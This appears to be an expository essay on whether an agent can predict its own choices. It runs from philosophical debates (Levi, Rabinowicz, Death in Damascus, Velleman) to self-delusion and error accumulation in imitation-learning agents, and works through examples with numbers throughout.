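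The reviewer's sketch depends on the exaggeration. Suppose instead that the switch copies the agent's belief exactly, as a follower would. If the agent gives probability w to the hypothesis that it controls a given switch, its belief x about that switch must satisfy x = wx + (1 − w)/2. Unless w is 1, the only solution is one half. The agent must therefore expect both switches to behave like fair coins. Both do, so it never finds out which one it controls.

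## Can an agent that is still deliberating forecast its own choice?

An agent that consults its self-model before acting assigns a probability to its own next action. Some philosophers hold that nobody can do this while still deciding what to do. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Wolfgang Spohn argued for a version of the view in 1977. If they are right, an agent that acts on a forecast of its present choice isn't deliberating about that choice.

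Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes two theses about a person choosing among options. The weak thesis is that she doesn't give any option a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she doesn't give the options any probabilities at all. Both apply only to her current choice. Levi accepts that she can assign a probability to what she will choose next week, and that an onlooker can assign one to what she will choose today.

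The strong thesis also rules out some probabilities for events other than the agent's own actions. In an example from the philosopher Alan Hájek, a man is deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he assigns a probability of 0.3 to her worrying, he must assign the same probability to his going to Iraq. So if he can't assign a probability to going, he can't assign one to her worrying either. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, counts these missing probabilities as a reason to reject the thesis, because they would arise every time someone deliberated.

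Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, considers the separate claim that even a fully informed forecaster can't always predict a free agent. The obvious example is a contrarian who hears each forecast and does the opposite. Levi and Spohn's thesis is about the agent's own view of its choice, and it would hold even if everyone else could predict that choice perfectly.

### Betting on your own action

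Many theorists measure a person's probabilities by the bets she would accept, a method that Frank Ramsey developed in the 1920s. Suppose a bet pays $200 if it rains, and she is equally willing to buy or sell it for $90. Her probability of rain is then 90/200, or 0.45.

Now suppose she is about to press L for 1 or R for 10, and someone offers her a bet on L that costs 20 and pays 30. If she buys it and presses L, she gets 11, which is more than the 10 she would get from R, so she does both. If the bet costs 10 and pays 15, the odds are the same, but buying it and pressing L would leave her with 6, so she refuses. Her answer depends on the net gain and not on the odds, so we can't infer from it what probability she assigns to pressing L. This is Spohn's argument as Rabinowicz reconstructs it.

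Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers a bet that the person will press R. Because she prefers R anyway, she can pay any price up to the full prize without losing money. If her probability of pressing R is the highest price she would pay, as a fraction of the prize, then she is certain she will press R. But Levi also holds that an option isn't open to someone who is certain she won't take it. L would therefore not be an option, and the same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every decision, leaving nothing for principles of rational choice to rule out. Levi avoids this by denying that she should have probabilities for her options.

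Rabinowicz replies that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle would change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, paying full price for a bet on R is safe only for an agent who is sure she will press R. Levi answers that while the agent is deliberating, the bet and the button form a single choice, so that doubt cannot arise. To consider the bet on its own, she would have to stop treating which button to press as her own choice.

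Levi has the stronger argument in this exchange, but it doesn't settle whether a deliberating agent has probabilities for her own actions. Rabinowicz concedes that offering a bet on an action can change how likely the action is, and concludes that bets are a poor way to measure such probabilities. But the action could still have had a probability before the bet was offered, just as a thimbleful of water has a temperature before a cold thermometer changes it. Rabinowicz also describes a bet that wouldn't interfere. The person names a price and agrees to either buy or sell a bet on R at that price, with no idea which it will be, so she gains no new reason to press either button. If she judges the deal by its worst case, the only price she can accept is the one that matches her probability. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare.

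Ordinary bets would work on a follower. Suppose it has heard a forecast of 0.37 for R, and it evaluates bets by expected payoff but still presses R with probability 0.37. A bet that pays 1 if it presses R is then worth 0.37 to it, because no bet can change what it presses. Levi describes the same betting behaviour in a person who predicts which of two acts she will perform but has no control over it. By that test, the follower doesn't decide which button to press, although it does decide whether to take the bet.

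### Being certain before deciding

Levi's argument depends on the premise that certainty closes off an option. Hieronymi rejects this premise in *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a paper for the Aristotelian Society. Suppose a woman is considering whether to adopt a child, and her best friend is confident that she will. She trusts her friend's judgement, so she becomes certain too. But she hasn't decided yet, because she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. As she works through them and comes to favour adoption, she doesn't need to suspend her belief that she will adopt.

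Hieronymi's explanation is that whether an outcome is certain is a separate question from whether a person can influence it. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of developing a fatal illness whatever she does, and it would be unreasonable for her to try to decide whether to get it. The adoption is certain, but only because the person making it will decide on it, so deciding still makes sense.

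This defends self-prediction, but not the follower's use of it. Hieronymi argues that predicting and deciding answer different questions. I predict whether I will go for a walk from evidence, but I decide whether to go by weighing reasons such as the fresh air and the cold. In one of the paper's examples, neuroscientists implant a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her they will make her take a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, but her belief doesn't make her walk. To walk intentionally, she must also decide to. A follower skips this decision because its forecast leads straight to the action.

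Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of Levi's thesis that doesn't depend on bets. They start from an observation that the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. Someone who asks herself whether she believes it is raining normally thinks about the weather, not about her own mind. Similarly, if a guest house owner asks a guest whether she wants toast and whether she expects to order it, she has no separate answer to the second question while she is deciding. She can only think about whether to have toast.

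A guest's phone could predict her breakfast order from her past orders. Liu and Price reply that the phone isn't part of the agent in the relevant sense, because it takes no responsibility for the order. They accept that someone could call the guest and her phone together an "extended agent", and that the thesis wouldn't apply to it. A guest who always ordered what her phone predicted would be following a forecast, and would have stopped deliberating about what to order.

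Hájek finds it odd that a person's probabilities should vanish when she starts deliberating and reappear when she stops, especially as she knows more about her own mind than onlookers do. Liu and Price think this is normal for anyone who takes time to think. For example, Miss Marple was 75 per cent sure before lunch that the butler did it, but she found new evidence at lunch and is still thinking it over. Reporting that she is 75 per cent sure would be misleading, but no other number is right until she has finished. Someone could insist that 75 per cent is still her probability, and Liu and Price suspect that much of the dispute is about such choices of words.

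### What use is the probability?

Spohn's simpler argument is that people choose the act they like most, whatever its probability, so a probability would play no part in the choice. White illustrates the point in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* with someone who is wondering whether to get out of bed and thinks she will probably stay there. Suppose she treats this as a reason to get up. If it persuades her, she is no longer likely to stay in bed, so she no longer has that reason. The prediction can't be a reason to stay in bed either, since it is up to her whether it comes true.

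Rabinowicz answers that a deliberator needn't discard a probability she already has about her own choice, because it does no harm even if it is useless. It may also save her effort, since she needn't think long about an option that looks poor and that she is unlikely to take.

James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, gives these probabilities a larger role. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote Joyce's view that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". But Joyce also holds that an agent's beliefs about what she will decide help cause what she does. As she comes to see that R is better, she becomes more confident that she will decide on R, and once she is certain, she has decided. Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi differ mainly in vocabulary. Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief, whereas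 Ramsey would have kept the two separate.

Joyce's agent and a follower that hears a forecast of 1 for R are both certain of pressing R, and both press it. But Joyce's agent became certain because R's payoff is 9 higher, while the follower would have been equally certain of L if the forecaster had said L. A follower therefore acts on a belief without deciding, even on the account most favourable to self-prediction. A decision can still enter in two ways. The follower may have chosen its forecaster, as a diner may decide to let her friend order for her. Or the forecaster may choose among forecasts by their payoffs, as FixDT requires, in which case it is the forecaster that decides.

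### When a self-forecast changes which action looks best

The two buttons pay the same whatever the agent expects to do. In other situations, an agent's expectations about its own action are evidence about the world, which can change what it should do. The best-known case comes from a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978 and that Armendt (2019) retells in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

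Death works from an appointment book, written weeks earlier, that predicts which city the man will be in. He dies if the prediction is right and lives otherwise. Suppose the book is right nine times in ten, whichever city he chooses, and count survival as 1 and death as 0. If p is his probability of going to Aleppo, his probability that the book names Aleppo is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p.

Under causal decision theory, he judges each city by what going there would bring about. He can't change the book, so he uses his current beliefs about what is in it. If p is his probability of going to Aleppo, then going is worth 0.9 − 0.8p and staying in Damascus is worth 0.1 + 0.8p. When he is sure he will stay, Aleppo is worth 0.9 and Damascus 0.1, and these values are reversed when he is sure he will go. The decision is self-frustrating, because expecting to choose either city makes the other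 look better.

A forecast can also be self-reinforcing, making whichever option the agent expects to choose look better. Suppose instead that the book belongs to a benefactor, who will wait in the city it names with a gift worth 2 in Aleppo or 1 in Damascus. Aleppo is then worth 0.2 + 1.6p and Damascus 0.9 − 0.8p. If the man is sure he will go to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 1.8 and Damascus 0.1. If he is sure he will stay in Damascus, Aleppo is worth 0.2 and Damascus 0.9.

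In 1983 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for such cases. An action is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as every alternative once the agent supposes that she has settled on it. As *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains, Jeffrey meant the test to reconcile causal decision theory with evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for. Neither city is ratifiable when Death keeps the book, but both are when the benefactor keeps it, including the one that leads to the smaller gift.

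In the two-button game, R is ratifiable and L isn't, because an agent that has settled on L can still see that R's payoff is 9 higher. A forecast of L still comes true for a follower, so ratifiability is a stricter test than being a fixed point. It rules out this bad forecast by comparing payoffs, which a follower never does.

Gibbard's *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992) shows that this kind of instability can arise without a predictor. Suppose smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, and the gene also makes them reckless enough to smoke even when they know this. A man who finds himself about to smoke has reason to think he has the gene, so he should stop. If he finds himself about to refrain, he probably lacks the gene and could safely smoke. At some probability of smoking between these extremes, both options look equally good. Gibbard calls a strategy like this weakly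 self-ratifying, because to a person who adopts it, no alternative looks better but some look equally good.

### A run of deliberation

Brian Skyrms developed a theory of how an agent might reach such a balance by deliberating in steps. She works out how good her options look, adjusts her probabilities for what she will do, then evaluates the options again. Skyrms requires that the adjustment "seek the good", which with two options means raising the probability of whichever looks better. *Dynamic Deliberation* defines a deliberational equilibrium as a decision, or a state of indecision, that further deliberation would leave unchanged.

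One simple rule of this kind subtracts the value of Damascus from the value of Aleppo and adds the difference to p, stopping at 0 or 1 if the result would fall outside that range. Suppose the man threatened by Death starts with a 0.2 probability of going to Aleppo.

| Step | Probability of going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
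| 2 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Each swing is 0.6 times as large as the one before, and p settles at 1/2, where both cities are worth 0.5. If he moved p by only half the difference, it would approach 1/2 without overshooting, and if he moved it by more than 1.25 times the difference, it would never settle. Armendt notes that deliberators can guarantee convergence by damping their adjustments as they go.

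The balance need not be at even odds. If the ride makes going to Aleppo worse by 0.08, the two cities look equally good to the man when p is 0.45. Reaching a balance also doesn't make him safe. At p = 1/2 he thinks the book is equally likely to list either city, but he also thinks it probably lists whichever one he ends up in, so he still expects to die with probability 0.9. A coin toss that Death couldn't foresee would reduce this to 0.5. Some versions of the story rule this out by having Death hunt down anyone who tosses a coin.

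Deliberation has now given the man no reason to prefer either city, but he must still be in one of them tomorrow. Schwarz points out in *Dicing with death* that something other than deliberation must break the tie. A follower can do this because it draws its action from its probabilities. In another post, Schwarz doubts that deliberation should always end in indecision. If Death predicts correctly only 60 per cent of the time, but Death's sister kills anyone who ends up unsure, the man should pick a city, even though neither choice is ratifiable.

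When the benefactor keeps the book, the same rule leads the man to a definite choice. From p = 0.4 he moves to 0.66 and then to 1, and goes to Aleppo. From p = 0.2 he moves to 0 and stays in Damascus, where he can expect 0.9 instead of the 1.8 he could expect in Aleppo. The dividing line is at about 0.29. His starting point can therefore halve his expected payoff, even though he seeks the good at every step.

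The deliberator's probabilities respond to how good the options look. In the two-button game, this rule would take any starting probability to R in one step, because R is always worth 9 more. A follower that hears a forecast of 0.37 stays at 0.37, even though R is still worth 9 more. In the Damascus case, a follower that hears "Aleppo" rides to Aleppo, although a deliberator who believed that forecast would turn back. A deliberator settles at a probability between 0 and 1 only when the options look equally good, while a follower stays at any probability it is given, whatever its options are worth.

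### Intention as a self-fulfilling belief

In David Velleman's theory of intention, ordinary human agents resemble followers. People want to know what they are doing, and this gives them a motive to do what they expect themselves to do. Velleman takes an intention to be an expectation of this kind. When I intend to go for a walk, I expect to go, my expectation gives me a motive to go, and I form it partly because I want it to come true. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* points out that such a theory is attractive partly because it might explain how people know what they are about to do without positing anything more mysterious than ordinary beliefs.

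How closely this resembles following a forecast depends on the strength of the motive. Suppose a person facing the two buttons values doing what she expects of herself at 2. If she expects to press L, L is worth 3 to her and R is worth 10, so she presses R and her expectation is wrong. She would press L only if the motive were worth more than 9. If L alone were worth 9 instead of 1, however, a motive worth 2 would be enough. A weak motive could therefore let expectations settle choices between nearly equal options without leading anyone into a serious mistake.

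Rae Langton objects that people who form intentions in this way believe something without evidence. Before I decide to go for a walk, I may have no evidence that I will go. If I believe it anyway because I want it to be true, that looks like wishful thinking.

Velleman answers that forming the belief creates the evidence for it. If I know that believing I will walk would make me walk, and that believing I won't would keep me at home, then either belief will be well supported as soon as I have it. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. Joyce accepts the idea and adds that the process would be wishful thinking if the beliefs weren't self-fulfilling. Another answer is to deny that intentions are beliefs. Ramsey treated one's present action as something to make true or false, not something to find out. On that view, the belief that I will walk comes after the intention, which is my evidence for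 it. Hieronymi suggests that people are entitled to rely on their own agency until something shows that they can't, so they can go directly from reasons for acting to a view of what they will do.

Velleman answers the objection that the agent believes without support, but his answer is too permissive to guide anyone. Epistemic freedom would equally entitle a follower to believe that it will press L or that it will press R. If people usually use this freedom well, it is because their desires determine which belief they adopt.

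The answer also applies only to the extent that the belief is self-fulfilling. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* discusses Berislav Marušić's case of someone who is thinking of training for a marathon but has kept only about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. Suppose her probability of completing the training would be 0.15 if she were sure she would fail and 0.65 if she were sure she would succeed, rising evenly in between. Confidence helps her a good deal, but the only correct forecast is still 0.3. She can't give herself evidence that she will succeed just by believing it, so she must either resolve to run while expecting to fail or believe more than her evidence supports.

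### Planning around your own lapses

Vavova compares this runner with one who will certainly train but can enter the race only by winning a lottery, with a 30 per cent chance. A bookmaker could offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to treat her own resolve as a lottery, because whether she keeps training is up to her. Vavova still allows her to take her record into account. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can use that knowledge to improve her chances, by arranging support and not trying to quit in a stressful month.

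White considers when someone may treat their own expected lapse as a fact to plan around. A man who has come into money says he will probably gamble it away at the track. He agrees that saving it would be better, but insists that he is only predicting, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. He is speculating about something he could decide. If he then gambles because he expected to, he has followed his own forecast, and the forecast was accurate.

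But people do have to manage their own faults. In White's other main example, someone would like to call her mother on Mother's Day but knows that she usually says something cruel when she does. Suppose a kind call is worth 10, no call 0 and a cruel call −10, and she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance she will be cruel. The expected value of calling is −6, so she does better not to call. But nothing prevents her from calling and being kind, which would be best, so to some philosophers it seems evasive to use her own future cruelty as an excuse for not calling.

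White points out that Levi and Spohn's thesis doesn't forbid the caller's reasoning, because she is predicting a later action and not the one she is deciding on. White accepts that the caller may be right not to call, but denies that expected value settles every such case. White argues for a constraint against opportunism, under which people may not use a lapse they foresee to pursue interests they would have to set aside if they were better or stronger. Suppose the caller would also like to play golf that afternoon, and that a kinder person would give up the golf to make the call. She may skip the call to spare her mother's feelings, but on White's principle the golf shouldn't count as a reason to skip it.

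Hieronymi distinguishes being certain that something will happen from being unable to influence it. It makes sense to plan around something that no decision of ours can change, such as the fact that we will die one day, and Hieronymi calls this the fatalistic attitude. The gambler's mistake is to take that attitude towards an action that depends on his own decision. It would be the same mistake if his prediction were certain to come true.

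Like a one-step improver, the caller relies on a forecast of her later conduct when deciding whether to call. Not calling protects her mother if the forecast is right. But if she would have been kind this year, she won't find out, because she never calls.

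## When a forecast is bad, does experience correct it?

A weather forecaster can learn from a record of past days because her forecasts didn't affect the weather. When an agent follows forecasts of its own behaviour, its record consists of actions those forecasts caused. Learning from this record makes the forecasts more accurate, but on average it doesn't make the actions better.

### A forecaster that counts presses

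Suppose a follower plays the two-button game repeatedly while the forecaster counts the presses. The forecaster starts its count with one imagined press of each button so that it can make a first forecast. In each round, its forecast for R is R's share of the count. The follower presses R with that probability, and the forecaster adds the press to the count.

The first forecast gives R a probability of 1/2. If the follower presses R, the count is two to one and the next forecast is 2/3. The chance that it presses R twice is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two presses of L is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one press of each. In general, after n presses, every number of R presses from 0 to n is equally likely. Probabilists call this process Pólya's urn. In their version, someone draws a ball at random from an urn with one black and one white ball, returns it with another ball of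 the same colour, and repeats.

Each press changes the forecast less than the one before, so R's share eventually settles. It is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. If it settles near one half, the forecast is typically within about 0.05 of the final value after 100 presses, and within about 0.005 after 10,000. Two followers with the same starting count might settle at 0.08 and 0.93. Both forecasters would then be accurate, but the first follower would average 1.72 per press and the second 9.37.

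The expected payoff stays at 5.5 for every press, because the forecast is as likely to drift in a good direction as in a bad one. For example, a forecast of 2/3 based on a count of two to one rises to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and falls to 1/2 with probability 1/3, so its expected value is still 2/3.

If the forecaster starts with three imagined presses of L and one of R, the first forecast for R is 1/4 and the follower's expected payoff is 3.25. The expected payoff is still 3.25 on the millionth press, so the imagined presses have lowered it permanently. The share of R can still settle anywhere, but low values are now more likely, and it has only a one in eight chance of ending up above one half.

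The same counting method works well for an agent that ignores the forecasts. If the agent presses R seven times in ten, the forecast approaches 0.7 from any starting count, because real presses eventually outnumber the imagined ones in that count. Real presses also outnumber imagined ones when the agent follows the forecasts, but the imagined presses have then influenced the real ones through those forecasts.

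A slight tendency towards the better button corrects a bad forecast only slowly. Suppose the follower presses R one time in ten whatever the forecast is, and otherwise follows the forecast. Like the motor built to favour the right action, it has 1 as its only fixed point, and the forecasts approach it. But with a starting count of one for each button, the average forecast is only about 0.73 after 1,000 presses and 0.86 after a million. Halving the remaining gap takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the follower has already played, because old presses that followed worse forecasts stay in the count.

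### Drawing a policy once and keeping it

The urn is a special case of a more general result. A Bayesian self-model starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each policy the agent might have. After each action, it raises the probability of the policies that made that action likely and lowers that of the others. Its forecast for the next action is the average of the policies' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities.

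Let M(a₁a₂a₃) be the probability that the self-model initially gives to a sequence of three actions. By the definition of conditional probability, its forecast for the second action, once it has seen the first, is M(a₁a₂)/M(a₁). The forecast for the third is M(a₁a₂a₃)/M(a₁a₂). A follower draws each action from the current forecast, so the probability that it produces the whole sequence is

M(a₁) × M(a₁a₂)/M(a₁) × M(a₁a₂a₃)/M(a₁a₂) = M(a₁a₂a₃).

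This is the chain rule of probability. The intermediate terms cancel, however long the sequence is, leaving the prior-weighted average of each policy's probability of producing the sequence. An agent that drew one policy at random from the prior and always kept it would produce the sequence with the same probability.

The result also holds if the world responds to the agent's actions. The responses depend on what the agent has done, so they add the same factors to both calculations. The follower's expected payoff is therefore the average of the policies' expected payoffs, weighted by the prior. In the urn with one imagined press of each button, the prior is uniform over policies that press R with a fixed probability. Their payoffs are spread evenly from 1 to 10, so they average 5.5.

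A prior can also include policies that respond to payoffs. Suppose the agent will press ten times, and its self-model considers three policies:

| Policy | Prior probability | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always press L | 0.5 | 10 |
| Always press R | 0.3 | 100 |
| Try L, then R, then keep pressing whichever paid more | 0.2 | 91 |

The follower's expected total is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 91, or 53.2. It presses L first with probability 0.7. If it does, the self-model assigns a probability of 5/7 to "always L" and 2/7 to the policy that tries both buttons. If the follower then presses R, only the policy that tries both buttons fits the record, so the follower keeps pressing R as that policy requires.

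The self-model became certain of the third policy before the agent received the payoff of 10, so this apparent learning from experience did not depend on that payoff. The self-model would have become equally certain if R's payoff had been zero. The update compares only how likely each policy made the agent's actions, so payoffs don't affect it. They influence the follower only if it draws a policy that takes them into account, which has probability 0.2 in this example. Self-AIXI also has a prior over its own policies, but it compares payoffs before it acts.

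The derivation assumes that the self-model is separate from the agent's beliefs about the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine this assumption for variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using a prior over all environments a program can approximate. If the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent, the agent's actions are not evidence about its environment. If the agent instead has a single prior over whole histories, each hypothesis predicts both actions and observations. Hypotheses that predicted the agent's actions then gain weight, so the agent also gives more credence to what they imply about the world.

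### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

Such a link between actions and the world is useful when an agent learns by watching someone else. If an expert driver brakes, there is probably something on the road. But an agent that imitates the driver by following a forecast of what she would do may brake by chance and then conclude from its own braking that there is something on the road.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this mistake self-delusion. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A forecaster watches her without knowing where the prize is. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

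An agent uses this forecaster to decide which box to open. It opens box 1 with probability 1/2, as the forecast says. If it opens box 1 and treats that choice as the expert's, it concludes that the prize must be there. It would have been equally certain about box 2 if it had opened that instead, but its real chance of finding the prize is one half.

Opening the box would reveal the mistake, but in other cases the outcome is less informative. Ortega and colleagues also tested an agent with five levers. One lever paid off with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. The agent imitated an expert who knew which lever was best. The expert pulled that lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

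Suppose the agent begins by pulling lever 3 and gets nothing. Its probability that lever 3 is the best changes as follows:

| | Before the pull | After the pull | After seeing no payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent counts its own pull as evidence | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| The agent doesn't count its own pull | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

In the first row, the agent becomes more confident in lever 3 even though the lever has just failed to pay. The expert would be six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it were the best lever as if another lever were, so the agent's pull multiplies the odds in favour of lever 3 by six. The missing payoff divides them by only three, which leaves them doubled. The agent's odds on a lever rise whenever it pulls that lever, whether or not the lever pays.

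An agent that counts its own pulls as evidence of which lever is best can stay on the wrong lever indefinitely. If it is nearly sure that a bad lever is the best, it pulls that lever about six times in ten. Those pulls strengthen its belief more than the other pulls and the poor payoffs together weaken it. Three such agents made 20 pulls each. One used a bad lever 19 times, another used a bad lever 14 times, and the third happened to settle on the best lever. All three agents that didn't count their own pulls were mostly using the best lever by the end.

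The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, a term from the mathematics of causation for setting a variable from outside. Let θ stand for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for the outcome. Someone watching the expert should update in proportion to

P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

An agent that chose a itself, without knowing θ, should leave out the middle term, which is the probability that the expert would have chosen a if θ were true. The agent can still learn about θ from the outcome, but its own choice of a is not evidence about θ. If the agent can see θ, both formulas give the same answer, so self-delusion can occur only when θ is hidden from the agent.

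Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, had already explained the point with a story about a statistician who fits a model to data and uses it to simulate more. She would never treat the simulated data as further evidence, because they only reflect what the model already implied. But if someone responds to her simulation, she can learn from the response.

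An agent that follows this advice ends up using Thompson sampling, a well-known method of choosing under uncertainty. At each step it draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs, acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true, and updates on the outcome alone. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) points out that this method can take exponentially longer than the best possible plan, or never find the right action. Suppose one hypothesis recommends action A and the other action B, and the agent can only tell them apart by choosing the same action ten times in a row. A planner would do this in ten steps, but an agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step is in effect tossing a fair coin each time, and needs 1,023 steps on average.

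An agent can also learn not to treat its own actions as evidence about the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues describe a training method in which the agent acts, and then an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what she would have done in the same situation. The agent's score depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action, not on the action it took. Recordings of the expert aren't enough, because they don't show what she would have done after the agent's mistake. Getting around this limit was an open problem in 2021.

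Later work has identified when recordings of an expert are enough for an imitator to match the expert's performance. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a test that uses a diagram of what influences what. If the diagram passes, an imitator can match the expert by basing its actions on the right variables. In one simulation, an imitator that used the diagram did so, while one that copied the expert's behaviour did not. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) deals with a harder case, in which the hidden facts change over time and the expert knows only some of them. Exact imitation is then impossible, so the aim is to get as close as possible. These methods still require some knowledge or assumptions about what is hidden.

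### Expecting to play like someone else

An imitator can also be wrong about its own future moves. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) call this predictor-policy incoherence in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. The agent avoids a good option because it expects to spoil it later, like the caller who expects to be cruel on the phone. But this expectation is false, and comes from watching other players.

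Their example is a three-round game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever she does next. A player who starts with a diamond and later chooses a heart always loses.

Suppose a forecaster has watched many people play at random. A player who starts with a diamond wins only if she chooses two more, which happens a quarter of the time. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart.

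In each round, an agent asks the forecaster what a winner would do and follows the answer. It starts with a heart two times in three. If it starts with a diamond, the forecaster will predict diamonds in the next two rounds, because every winner who started with a diamond kept choosing diamonds. The agent would therefore win every time it started with a diamond. It usually starts with a heart because the first-round forecast is based on players who often made mistakes later.

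More games by random players wouldn't help, because the forecaster already predicts those players correctly. Douglas and colleagues propose retraining the forecaster on the agent's own games. When the agent starts with a diamond, it always goes on to win. So each time the forecaster learns from the agent's games and again predicts what a winner would do, the agent's odds of starting with a diamond double.

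| Player | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Agent trained on random players | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to the best policy in any finite game of a fixed length that ends in a win or a loss. The proof requires the agent to start with some chance of taking every action in every situation. An action with no chance of being taken never appears in the agent's games, so retraining can't reveal that it is good.

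The forecaster in the card game learns what winners did, so its updates depend on the results of actions. The card game therefore doesn't contradict the urn, in which learning from the agent's own actions never improved the average payoff. Suppose a press of L succeeds one time in ten, a press of R always succeeds, and the agent starts by pressing each half the time. If the forecaster learns from all the agent's presses, the forecast for R stays at 1/2 on average. If it learns only from the successful presses, the forecast rises to 10/11 and then to 100/101.

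The same difference explains why Ortega and colleagues warn against retraining a language model on its own writing. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. They say that if developers add a large amount of the model's writing to its training data, retraining will only confirm its delusions. The added text contains the model's guesses but no information about whether they were right.

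Douglas and colleagues tested their ideas on small neural networks. In one experiment, they trained a network to open a padlock with 15 switches, using games played by experts who knew the code. Ten of the switches had the same correct setting in every game, but the other five were set at random, so the network couldn't learn them. It could only learn that the experts' last moves always opened the lock, and it predicted that its own would too.

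The network then trained on its own games, with each failed attempt marked as a failure. A measure of its delusion, based on the gap between its predicted and real chance of opening the lock, fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. Retraining corrected the network's predictions but couldn't give it the five settings that only the experts knew. The expert games were still useful, since a network trained only on random moves succeeded in 0.05 per cent of its attempts.

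In the other experiment, a network was trained on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and then predicted what a winner would do. It played against an opponent that moved at random, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw. When it went first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining. When it went second, its average rose from 0.62 to 0.68, even though it had gone first in all the retraining games.

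However, the measured incoherence didn't decrease steadily. When the network went first, incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. Douglas and colleagues point out that their theorem only guarantees a decrease in the long run. The experiment therefore supports the claim that retraining improves play, but it doesn't show that reduced incoherence was the reason. Douglas and colleagues didn't test full-sized language models.

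### How errors accumulate over a long sequence

Even if nothing is hidden, an imitator that makes a small mistake may end up in a situation the expert never faced. With no example to follow there, it is more likely to make another mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) illustrates the effect with a simple worst case, in which the imitator goes wrong with probability ε at each step and never recovers from its first mistake.

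If ε is one in a thousand, the imitator spends an average of about 4.9 of its first 100 steps off course. Over 200 steps, the average is about 18.8, nearly four times as many. An imitator that could recover at once would average 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200. As long as the number of steps off course stays small compared with the length of the task, it grows with the square of that length, because a longer task gives the imitator more chances to go wrong and leaves it off course for longer when it does.

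Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The imitator attempts the task, and the expert says what she would have done in each situation the imitator reached. The imitator adds these answers to its training data and tries again. If the expert can recover from the imitator's mistakes within a few steps, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the length of the task. They tested DAgger on a car-racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

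Like the training method that Ortega and colleagues proposed for self-delusion, DAgger has an expert correct the agent on the agent's own path, but the two methods address different problems. An imitator that could perfectly predict the expert's moves from what it sees would have little need of DAgger, but it could still delude itself about something only the expert can see, however much recorded behaviour it learned from.

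Errors don't always grow so quickly. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that simple copying can do much better if the imitator trains with the log score. They assume that the expert never acts at random, that the imitator can represent the expert's policy exactly, and that it can apply what it learns at one step to the others. Under these assumptions, if the total reward has a fixed range, the number of examples the imitator needs doesn't depend on the length of the task. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators fell no further behind the experts on longer tasks.

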